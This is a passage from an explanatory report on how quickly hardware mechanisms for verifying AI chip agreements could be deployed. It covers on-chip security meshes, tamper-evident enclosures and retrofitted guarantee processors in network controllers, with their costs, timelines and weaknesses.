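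New factory space takes longer than any of these steps. In October 2026 Wei announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. TSMC expects to need at least 14 months even with ample money, eager customers and long experience with the process. If a security module required its own building, yield learning could begin only after a similar wait.

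Political pressure alone hasn't given SMIC high yields. An order would probably save more time by getting the work started than by speeding it up. Without a buyer, a mesh could remain at the research stage indefinitely, as the Philips coating did. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these mechanisms must start before policymakers need them, because hardware has long lead times. A government could pay for a test wafer and a draft kit layer now, for perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars, and decide later whether to require the mesh. That would cut most of the first year from the timetable.

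No single government could order all four foundries to act. The US government has direct authority over Intel and strong influence over American chip designers, but TSMC is based in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. CNAS notes that only a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, which makes coordination plausible outside China.

### Devices outside the chip

Devices added to finished accelerators could be ready sooner and could cover chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready to deploy within one to three years, and would take 2–10 person-years of work if it adapted existing seals, locks and cameras. They estimate that a complete retrofitted system would take two to four years if it is easy to connect to current hardware. They estimate that the research would cost $10–100 million.

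They consider the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster, the most promising place for the guarantee processor. It handles the traffic between machines and can read the accelerator's memory. Operators can already replace it, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. A new controller would still need a chip, but foundries could make it with existing manufacturing steps. A team could test the logic earlier on reprogrammable chips.

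Installation looks manageable. If equipping one four-accelerator tray took an hour, ten technicians could finish a cluster of 10,000 accelerators in about six weeks. They would need the operator's cooperation and a reliable list of the chips, and part of the cluster might have to stop running during the work.

External devices give weaker protection. Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted processor may be easier for an attacker to disconnect, and that a sophisticated owner might feed it false data when it tries to read the accelerator's memory. Some Cold War seals were reportedly broken too. These weaknesses matter less if inspectors visit often and an attacker would need to alter thousands of accelerators undetected.

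CNAS recommends introducing firmware protection first, then tamper evidence, then hardened chips. Under the timetable above, an agreement that began in 2028 could rely on firmware, seals, cameras and perhaps modified network controllers. The first accelerators with a built-in mesh might arrive a year or more later, and operators could use them first where inspectors have the least access.
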